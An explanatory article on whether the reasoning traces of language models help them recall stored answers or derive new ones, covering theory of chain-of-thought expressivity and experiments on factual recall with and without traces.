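# Reasoning traces as retrieval cues, and how to tell memorized answers from derived ones

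## What a reasoning trace is, and what it means to recall or derive an answer

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates between a question and its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought or intermediate tokens. Models that write a trace first do much better on mathematics, programming and science problems than models that answer straight away. Even researchers who doubt that the traces mean what they appear to mean accept that this gain is real, but researchers disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the trace mainly helps the model recall facts, worked solutions or methods from its training, a little like the way the first letter of a name can help someone remember it. Other explanations are that the extra text gives the model more computation, regardless of its content, or that the written steps do lead to the answer.

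### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text x, it computes a probability for every possible next token, usually written p(· | x). A selection rule picks one token, for instance the most probable, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and each run, called a forward pass, adds one token until the answer is complete. An answer of five tokens takes five forward passes, and a trace of a thousand tokens takes a thousand more.

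The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network influence one another. During pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in a large body of text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can then produce from its weights alone, without using a search engine or consulting documents.

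A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one early token can determine the rest of an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 downloadable models on factual questions that each had answered wrongly. The researchers started each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. When the correct answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. Because the correct token gives away part of the answer, the researchers also compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had given about the same probability. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer.

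Sok and colleagues compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state in human memory, in which a speaker cannot produce a familiar word until someone supplies its first sound. They do not claim that the two share a mechanism. Their experiment also needs an answer key, which a model in ordinary use does not have. But a reasoning trace comes before the answer too, and the models corrected most of the same errors when they generated their own reasoning first.

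### How reasoning models learn to write traces

At first, users got traces by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question, or by showing the model a few worked examples. A reasoning model doesn't need such prompts, because its developers have trained it to write a long trace before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make similar outputs more likely. It works best where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution.

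*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training run at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started from a pre-trained model and gave it a template with one marked space for reasoning and another for the answer. The training program rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, but did not grade the reasoning steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces lengthened to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the main release, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples in a more conversational style. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report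 can track*, an article in Transformer by writers of the safety report, developers of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

Rewarding correct answers favours any text that makes them more likely, whether the trace works through the problem or happens to bring up a remembered solution. Guo and colleagues interpret the longer traces, with their rechecking and changes of approach, as a sign that the model has learned better ways to reason. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) reject that interpretation in *Position*. They point out that this kind of training does not guarantee correct steps, and argue that the traces' growing length is partly an artefact of the algorithm spreading the reward evenly over all the tokens. They add that the traces' human tone may simply imitate the human writing in the training data.

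A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how hard it is to judge a trace by reading it. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles correctly on a coffee bean. When it rejects the pencil and the candle, though, it writes that they seem to fit well but gives a reason that would count against them. The text is consistent with the model having compared each candidate with the clues, but also with it having recalled a familiar answer because it wrote "coffee beans" next to "ground" and "morning".

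### Four things a model can recall

The word "recall" covers several different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The simplest kind of recall is reproducing text verbatim. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers split a training passage in two, give the model the first part, and check whether it produces the rest exactly. There may be more than one kind of verbatim recall. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts it into three types, modelled on everyday ways of talking about human memory. A predictor that uses these types is more accurate than a simple baseline without them at identifying which passages a model will memorize.

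A model can also recall a single fact, which could be worded in many ways. Researchers can test for this by asking about something the model has seen only in documents. *FictionalQA* notes that models very often learn facts without memorizing word for word any document that contains them. A search for copied sentences will therefore miss much of what a model has stored.

A solution template is a worked pattern for a narrow kind of problem, with blanks for the names and numbers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask readers to imagine one model that has seen three school word problems of a certain style and another that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work through its next problem, while the second may do little more than fill in a familiar template, and they compare this to muscle memory.

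Lastly, a model can recall a general procedure, such as the rule for finding the slope of a line through two points. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this procedural knowledge. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, count ideas and algorithms among the things a model can memorize, alongside verbatim text and facts. But a model that remembers a procedure has not memorized every answer the procedure can produce, just as a person who remembers how to do long division has not memorized the result of every division.

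Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" more strictly, to mean reproducing or retrieving an earlier token sequence "with near token-exact fidelity". It typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is an exam question that asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who had never seen the term could not work out. They distinguish memorization from comprehension, by which they mean associations between tokens that survive a paraphrase. For example, when a multiple-choice question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

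In their scheme, reasoning is a search. From an input x, the system reaches a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then further states sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), and it stops at the first step k where the goal test H(x, sₖ) equals 1. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the results of earlier steps, so a fixed recipe of three steps does not qualify. They add that contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data, can reduce a question meant to require search to one that requires only comprehension or memorization.

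These definitions are useful for designing tests, but the strict sense of memorization is too narrow for asking whether a trace helps a model recall an answer. A model that gives the right date in a new sentence has recalled the date without copying anything. Broader definitions fit this question better. A recalled, or memorized, answer is one that the model reproduces because the answer or a close variant was in the training data. A derived answer is one that the model reaches by combining steps, where the answer itself was not in the training data.

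### New answers from familiar steps

The two definitions do not separate all answers neatly. Ruis and colleagues asked a model with 7 billion parameters to calculate (7 − 4) × 7, and it wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. Any large collection of text is likely to contain both steps many times. A longer problem, ((7 − 4) × 7 + 6) ÷ 9, adds the steps 21 + 6 = 27 and 27 ÷ 9 = 3, which are just as familiar, but the whole expression may well appear nowhere in the training data. If so, the answer is derived, even though the model could have recalled every step and the rule about doing the brackets first, and only the combination would be new.

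"Recalled" and "derived" are therefore best treated as the ends of a range. Ruis and colleagues describe an answer at the recalled end as depending heavily on a few training documents that contain what the model retrieves, and one at the derived end as depending slightly on many loosely related documents that also help with many other questions. For simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, they found that the answers rarely appeared in the most influential documents, which places those problems towards the derived end, at least for the two models they studied.

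A model can recall a fact, derive it from other facts, or guess it. Hartmann and colleagues give an example in which the training data state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, but never that A studies at X. A model that answers X when asked where A studies may have combined the two facts, or it may have made a lucky guess. A model that had seen the answer stated outright could give the same reply. Hartmann and colleagues define memorization only roughly, as learning that involves little generalization, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet clearly distinguished the two.

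One approach is to test separately whether the model has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a model the opening of the Wikipedia passage in which a fact appears, cut off just before the key name, and do not let it write a trace. They count the fact as encoded if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable responses, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question set in the same passage. They then ask ordinary questions about the fact, with and without a trace. If the model reliably answers questions about an encoded fact only with a trace, they label the fact "recall with thinking". If the model fails the encoding test but answers correctly with a trace, they label it "inference without encoding". They warn that the encoding test can miss stored facts, so the model may have stored some of the facts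 in this last group.

### The retrieval-cue hypothesis and its rivals

The weak form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis holds that traces often aid recall. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot name the tenth king of Nepal when it answers directly, but can when it first lists the previous nine, even though the tenth name cannot be inferred from the others.

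The strong form holds that traces do little else. Gains in mathematics and programming would then come from traces that steer the model towards solutions it had already met, and a trace that reads like a proof would work because of what it resembles. Kambhampati and colleagues come close to this with a proposal that they themselves call speculative. They treat the trace as an addition PA to the original task T, one that improves the odds of success:

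P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is the model's output for the input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training teaches the model to produce a useful addition for each task, and the addition need not make sense to a human reader. Kambhampati and colleagues point to jailbreaks, in which strings of gibberish can get a model past its safety training. They suggest that the additions may bring a problem closer to the model's training data. This suggestion is weaker than the strong form, because a problem can resemble the training data without its answer being there. The inequality would also hold if the additions helped for a different reason.

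One can accept the weak form without accepting the strong form. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats a trace as useful for recall if it brings up the memory, whether or not it is deductive, but distinguishes this from the reasoning that models usually learn on mathematics and code. Evidence from questions about simple facts cannot establish the strong form, because these questions leave almost nothing to derive. A trace that helps answer them is therefore little evidence of how traces help with a hard proof.

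One rival explanation is that the trace acts as a computational buffer. Each extra token brings another forward pass, which the model may use for processing that never appears in the text. The other is that the trace carries a real derivation, in which each written result is used in the next step, as the 3 is used in 3 × 7. These explanations can all be partly right. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both a buffer effect and factual priming, the benefit of stating related facts, in a single model. Researchers can still distinguish between the explanations by changing the trace and observing the effect on the answer.

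| Change to the trace | Retrieval cue predicts | Computational buffer predicts | Derivation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with meaningless filler of the same length | The gain disappears | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Replace it with related facts that contain no steps towards the answer | Much of the gain remains | No more gain than from filler of that length | The gain disappears |
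| In (7 − 4) × 7, change the written 3 to a 5 | The stored answer, 21, or an unrelated error | Still 21 | 35 |

In the arithmetic test, an answer of 35 is evidence against recall of the whole solution, but the model may still have recalled each step, because the text "5 × 7" is itself a good cue for "35". For facts, Calderon and colleagues add the prediction that better recall can help only with facts the model has stored, whereas inference can also supply facts it never stored. They also consider the possibility that traces only make a model's answers more varied. In that case, at least one of many attempts would be more likely to be correct, but the model would not become consistently correct.

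Whether a good benchmark score will carry over to new problems depends on whether the model recalled or derived its answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that the more closely a model could complete a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version with a different answer. The distinction also affects which safeguards can work for dangerous knowledge. Developers can remove documents that contain a hazardous fact from the training data, but this achieves little if the model can derive the fact from the harmless documents that remain.

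## What theory says intermediate tokens can do

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can reach an answer to the same question through many different traces. Its chance of giving a particular answer is an average over all of them:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(trace | question) · p(answer | question, trace)

The sum covers every trace the model could write. The first factor is the probability that the model writes a given trace, and the second is the probability that it then gives the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers the question about the tenth king of Nepal correctly 5% of the time when it answers directly. In 30% of its traces it lists the earlier kings, and after such a list it names the right king 90% of the time. After its other traces, it is still right 5% of the time. Its overall probability of being right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7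 × 0.05 = 0.305, about six times its direct score, without having learned anything new.

Formally, a cue is a trace that makes a stored answer much more likely than it was without the trace. The trace has to do this before it mentions the answer, because after that the model only needs to copy. The answer must also be stored, but the formula doesn't capture this condition, since a trace that works out the answer raises the second factor just as a reminder does.

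### The case for cues

Kambhampati and colleagues, who treat a trace as an addition PA to the task T, describe finding a helpful addition as a function that the model has to learn:

PA = f(T, LLM)

Which added tokens help depends on the model as well as the task, so text that helps one model may do nothing for another. If only accuracy matters, the additions need not be words. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model could use arbitrary vectors, which are lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the network.

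They also argue that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the solution, beyond the fact that the trace changes the probabilities of the solution's tokens. But any text can affect a language model's output only by changing token probabilities. If a model writes that 7 − 4 = 3 and then multiplies the 3 by 7, the written 3 affects the answer in the same way. The prompt-addition view therefore does not by itself favour recall over derivation.

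Psychology offers a more specific account of how a cue could work. In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described human memory as a network of linked concepts. When a person processes one concept, activation spreads to related concepts, weakening as it goes, and makes them easier to retrieve. For example, thinking of a fire engine makes "red" easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues based their idea of factual priming on this theory. The analogy is loose, because a fact in a trace remains available to every later forward pass, however long ago the model wrote it. But the analogy does imply that facts must be related to the answer to work as cues.

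### The case for computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the results of the layer before it. In one forward pass, the model can therefore carry out only a fixed number of operations that depend on one another, however long the question is. A trace allows more of these operations, because each new token is fed back into the first layer and later passes can build on it.

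One example task is to find a ball that starts under one of five cups, given a long list of swaps between pairs of cups. The obvious method is to update the ball's position after every swap. A model with a trace can do this by writing down the position each time. Without a trace, it has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the length of the trace. They start with TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output the value that most of their inputs have.

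| Trace length for a question of n tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether a string has an odd number of ones |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, if anything | None known |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve | The five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

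The last two rows follow from a more general result. If a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, then some transformer can solve it with about t trace tokens. In the proof, the transformer imitates the machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how the model can then work out which symbol the machine is reading. It adds up the moves to find the current position, finds the token from the machine's last visit there, and reads the symbol from that token. The model is therefore looking things up in the trace rather than in memories from training.

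Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly proved, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that a transformer of fixed depth with T trace tokens can do whatever a circuit with T gates can do. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. Researchers believe the other three require many dependent steps: combining permutations (a general version of the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these three, models without a trace needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with a trace succeeded once they had a few layers.

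These results count against the strong form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis, at least as a claim about what traces can do. Five cups make ten possible pairs, so there are 10²⁰ lists of 20 swaps, far more than any training set could contain. A model that reliably finds the ball after random lists of that length cannot have stored all the answers, so it cannot be retrieving every answer from memory. It may still have learned from examples how to carry out a swap.

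It is less clear how far the theorems apply to real models. Merrill and Sabharwal make some idealized assumptions about the transformer's design, and they prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The claimed advantage of a trace also depends on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

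*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit that needs no such conjecture. The task is to apply L functions one after another, each to the result of the last. A transformer with L layers cannot do this in a single pass if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits of numerical precision and n is the length of the prompt. For one layer and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is only about 2.4, and with more layers it is even closer to 1. In even a small research model the left-hand side runs into the thousands, so the theorem does not restrict any model of realistic size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise cautions that the bound describes very long inputs and may have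 no bearing on ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts run to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

### Text as working memory

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if a trace carries a computation forward, it should not be read as an account of that computation. The paper asks the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. The board must hold whatever the solver needs to continue, but it need not show the mental work done between words, and the solver may write in a private code.

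Levy and colleagues describe a language model's situation in the same way. If Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M(Sₖ) is the token that the model produces from it, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The text so far is the only information that carries over from one forward pass to the next, so it is the state of the computation. Models also keep some internal results to save time, but they could recompute these from the text.

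Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program gets each number by multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. It needs the earlier numbers, but they do not show how it arrived at 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its trace would look wrong to a human reader but work just as well.

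The example is also relevant to recall, although Levy and colleagues do not use it that way. The Catalan numbers are well known, and a model that had memorized the sequence could write the same six numbers without doing any of the multiplication. A reader could not tell from the written state whether the model had recalled or derived the last number.

Levy and colleagues note that each extra token also adds a small, fixed amount of computing capacity, whatever the token is. But this extra capacity does not pass intermediate results to later steps. If a task needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, the trace has to carry intermediate results, even if in a form no human can read.

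### New answers from neighbouring facts

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the observation that most documents cover only a few closely related topics. An encyclopedia article about France names its capital but usually does not describe the capital's climate, which appears in the article about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes "Paris", because each step then resembles something in its training data. It could recall both facts and still derive an answer that no document had stated.

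A made-up example with three variables shows how this works. Suppose that geography books record which towns are on the coast and which have a harbour, while trade directories record which towns have a harbour and which have a fish market. No document mentions both the coast and fish markets. Of the coastal towns, 90% have a harbour. Of the towns with a harbour, 80% have a fish market, compared with 10% of those without, and being on the coast makes no further difference. Then:

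P(market | coast) = P(market | harbour) · P(harbour | coast) + P(market | no harbour) · P(no harbour | coast)

= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

This is the sum over traces again, with "harbour" and "no harbour" as the two possible traces. The model can learn every number on the right-hand side from its documents, but not the 0.73. A single trace mentions only one possibility, so it gives either 0.8 or 0.1, but the average over many traces approaches 0.73.

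Without a trace, the model must answer directly about a pair it has no data on. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the best-fitting model then treats all answers as equally likely, which here gives a probability of 0.5. In practice, they found that models tend to fall back on how common the answer is overall. If half of all towns are on the coast and 20% of inland towns have a harbour, that overall rate would be 0.485. The intermediate step still helps when learning is imperfect. If each learned probability were a weighted average of the true value (90%) and 0.5 (10%), going through the harbour would still give about 0.68.

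To test the idea, they generated artificial data from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small transformer on samples that each covered only part of a network. They kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together in the samples, then had the model predict one member of a pair from the other. When the samples covered neighbouring variables, the model predicted much better if it first generated values for the variables in between. It did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers chose them. Irrelevant variables did not help, which is evidence against a pure buffer effect.

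Two comparisons showed that the arrangement of the training data mattered. When each sample covered nearly the whole network, intermediate steps did not help substantially. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model did not learn reliable steps to chain together. For pairs that had appeared together in the neighbouring samples, the model's predictions were already almost perfect without intermediate steps.

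That last result does not fully carry over to large language models. Calderon and colleagues found that traces help even with simple facts that a model has already stored, especially where direct recall is weakest, so linking facts from separate documents cannot be their only benefit. The experiment by Prystawski and colleagues also used a far simpler world than the one ordinary text describes, and they say their result applies best to models that write steps without having seen worked examples in the prompt. The experiment does show that a model can produce new answers by chaining steps that are each familiar from training.

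Small steps may also help because each one involves a choice among fewer options. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering as a choice among m options and derives an error proportional to m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the model's representation of the text can vary. If d is 4, a direct choice among 10,000 answers has an error proportional to 100. Four successive choices among ten options can reach the same number of answers, but their errors add up to only 4 × √10, or about 12.6. With just four possible answers, a direct choice has the smaller error, at 2 compared with about 2.8 for two successive choices between two options. This would explain why long traces can make a model worse at easy tasks. The analysis applies equally to narrowing down a memory and to working through a proof.

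### Telling reasoning from memory

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* quotes Kambhampati as saying that it is in general "impossible" to tell whether a system solved a reasoning problem by reasoning or from memory. In a 2025 lecture, he compared a reasoning model to someone exercising with a trainer over the phone. The trainer asks for ten crunches and hears convincing noises, but can't tell whether the person did any.

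Kambhampati is right if an observer sees only a model's outputs and assumes no limit on the model's memory. For any finite set of questions, a large enough table could store every trace and answer that a reasoning system would give. The table would produce the same text as the system, so the observer could not tell them apart.

Real models, however, have limited memory. A system that stored a trillion cup problems would cover only one in a hundred million of the possible lists of 20 swaps. If it guessed on the rest, it would be right about a fifth of the time, and its chance of getting 100 random lists right would be negligible. The trainer analogy fits traces well in that a model can imitate the sound of effort, but it overlooks this kind of test. Crunches leave no result that the trainer could check over the phone, whereas a reasoning problem has an answer, and imitating effort will not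 produce that answer when the problem is unfamiliar.

Researchers with access to the training data can also check whether it contains the answer. If neither the answer nor a close variant is there, the model cannot have recalled it. It may still have guessed, so researchers need to ask many such questions. Prystawski and colleagues could be sure the answers were absent because they had generated all the data themselves. If the answer is in the data, the model may have either recalled it or derived it.

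If nobody had solved a problem when a model's training ended, the model can't have recalled the answer, and we can know this without access to the training data. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) remembers colleagues being extremely confident that it was 2, so a model that repeated expert opinion would probably have got it wrong. The model may still have recalled many of the methods it used, and we can't tell how many from the novelty of the result.

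## Experiments on recalling simple facts

Simple factual questions leave almost nothing to derive, whereas the training data could not have contained the matrix multiplication result. A model cannot work out from general principles who wrote an obscure novel, so if a reasoning trace makes it more likely to name the author, the trace has probably helped it remember.

### One model, with and without a trace

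Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can either write a trace or answer directly. They compared each model with itself in the two modes, so its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stayed the same. The models had no access to search or documents.

The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult, realistic factual questions. EntityQuestions is built from templates, and they picked four templates with many possible answers so that guessing would rarely work. These ask which company produces something, which music label represents an artist, who wrote a work, and whom a person married.

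They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 3 correct answers in 100, for example, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is about 27% and pass@50 is about 88%. Averaged over many questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 shows how many questions the model can get right at least once in 100 attempts.

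Traces raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the improvement was often larger at high k than for a single answer. It nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that traces bring up correct answers that the model would hardly ever give directly. If traces had only made fairly common answers more common, pass@k with and without traces should have converged as k grew.

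To sum up a whole curve in one number, they averaged the relative improvement over every k from 1 to 100 and gave each value a weight of k:

Ω = Σ k · (pass@k with trace − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ k

The result at k = 100 therefore counts a hundred times as much as ordinary accuracy. By this measure, less capable models gained more from traces.

The researchers also tested whether traces help because they break questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. The questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning showed no sign of gaining the most, as they should have if decomposition were the main benefit. That group was small and its margins of error were wide, so the comparison cannot exclude a modest effect.

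### What meaningless text can do

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of extra tokens, regardless of their content, by replacing each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original. With this filler, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% without a trace, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models not trained to reason or to use filler.

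Reasoning mode alone might improve the model's performance, perhaps because its training included more examples of that mode. To test this, the researchers ran a second version, also in reasoning mode, in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The longer filler consistently did better, so length itself made a difference.

One question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. When answering directly, the model incorrectly gave 2019. With a trace, it correctly gave 2018, although the trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Filler of the same length also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer.

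On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped until the whole input reached about 2,048 tokens, and performance declined progressively with inputs of 4,096 tokens or more. No length of filler helped as much as the model's real traces.

The buffer's share of the gain depends on the measure. With its real traces, the model's accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Those figures exclude 25 and 39 questions, respectively, so the comparison is rough, but filler seems to provide most of the benefit for a single answer. The trace's content matters more over many attempts, which Ω weights most heavily.

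### Related facts as cues

The real traces tended to list possible answers, describe a search plan or state related facts, and seldom contained step-by-step derivations. To test factual priming, Gekhman and colleagues had a model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that only repeated the question, or that linked it to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given.

Gemini-2.5-Flash then received the remaining facts either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on. Control versions used filler of about the same length. In both settings, the model did considerably better with the facts than with the filler. Even with reasoning off, a short list of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a list worked as well as the full trace and used far fewer tokens.

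For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without a reasoning trace, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With a trace, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that identified the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the trace with reasoning off. It still named Birendra. Given filler of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king. The remaining list rules out some wrong answers, including Prithvi, but the model must have already stored Birendra's name.

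This case is unusually clean. The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so in some other cases the model could have copied a name from the list. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the remaining facts helped less, but still much more than filler. But once the model has reached an answer in its trace, it may go on to state facts about that answer, and these would be unusually good clues even without the name.

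In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short linking facts. They gave these, along with a few retrieved facts that did not contain the answer, to a second model whose weights they kept fixed. Only the linking facts changed, so any improvement had to come from them. On three sets of multi-step questions, average accuracy rose from 24.4% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.4% to 33.2% for a slightly larger one. On single-step questions, the smaller model gained only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Ying and colleagues removed the answer from the retrieved facts but do not describe doing the same for the linking facts, so the first model may sometimes have recalled the answer and passed it on. Their result shows that written recall can help a model answer, but it is weaker evidence that related facts alone are enough.

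### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also recall false facts. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question and used a model with web search to check each extracted fact separately. They then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact.

| Question set | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers with at least one false fact |
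|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap arises because obscure topics lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of trace within each question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with true ones and fitted a line for each dataset. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the lines pass through zero, accuracy on a question that the model gets right half the time with true facts would fall to 42% or 43% with false ones. That is a relative loss of about 15%, compared with 36% and 55% in the table, so less than half of the gap would remain.

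Even this may be too high, because rates based on as few as ten traces are noisy, and noise flattens a fitted line. To avoid that problem, the researchers also calculated how accurate the model would be on each question if they kept only certain traces. Keeping traces that stated any facts raised average accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Each question has the same weight in all three averages, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains.

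The association is therefore real but modest among attempts at the same question. It does not prove that the false fact caused the error. A trace may contain a false fact because the model had already gone wrong in that attempt. The researchers did not test this by swapping true facts for false ones.

### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

If a trace works as a cue, it should help mainly with facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting about 4.5 million responses.

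One of their facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. For the encoding test, they gave the model two versions of the opening of the band's Wikipedia article. One broke off at "along with bassist", and the other ended with a question about the bassist's name. The model answered each version eight times. To pass, it had to get most of its gradable responses right on at least one version.

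A fact counted as known only if the model answered all four of a further set of questions correctly without seeing an article. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. The researchers ran these questions with and without a trace and sorted the facts into five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
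| Direct recall | Yes | Without a trace | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with a trace | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with a trace | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

The strongest models in the study had encoded 95–98% of the facts, so most of their errors concerned facts they had stored. Rare facts were encoded nearly as often as popular ones but were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. A reasoning trace added about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

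The encoding test deliberately gives the model a strong cue, so the model might get the answer from the passage instead of recalling it. The researchers chose answers that were hard to guess and did not appear in the passage. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model they tested, saw the same passages and passed for only 14% of the facts, so not every fluent model can infer the answers from the text. A larger model might still infer some answers from clues that a small one cannot use, which would make the 95–98% figure somewhat too high.

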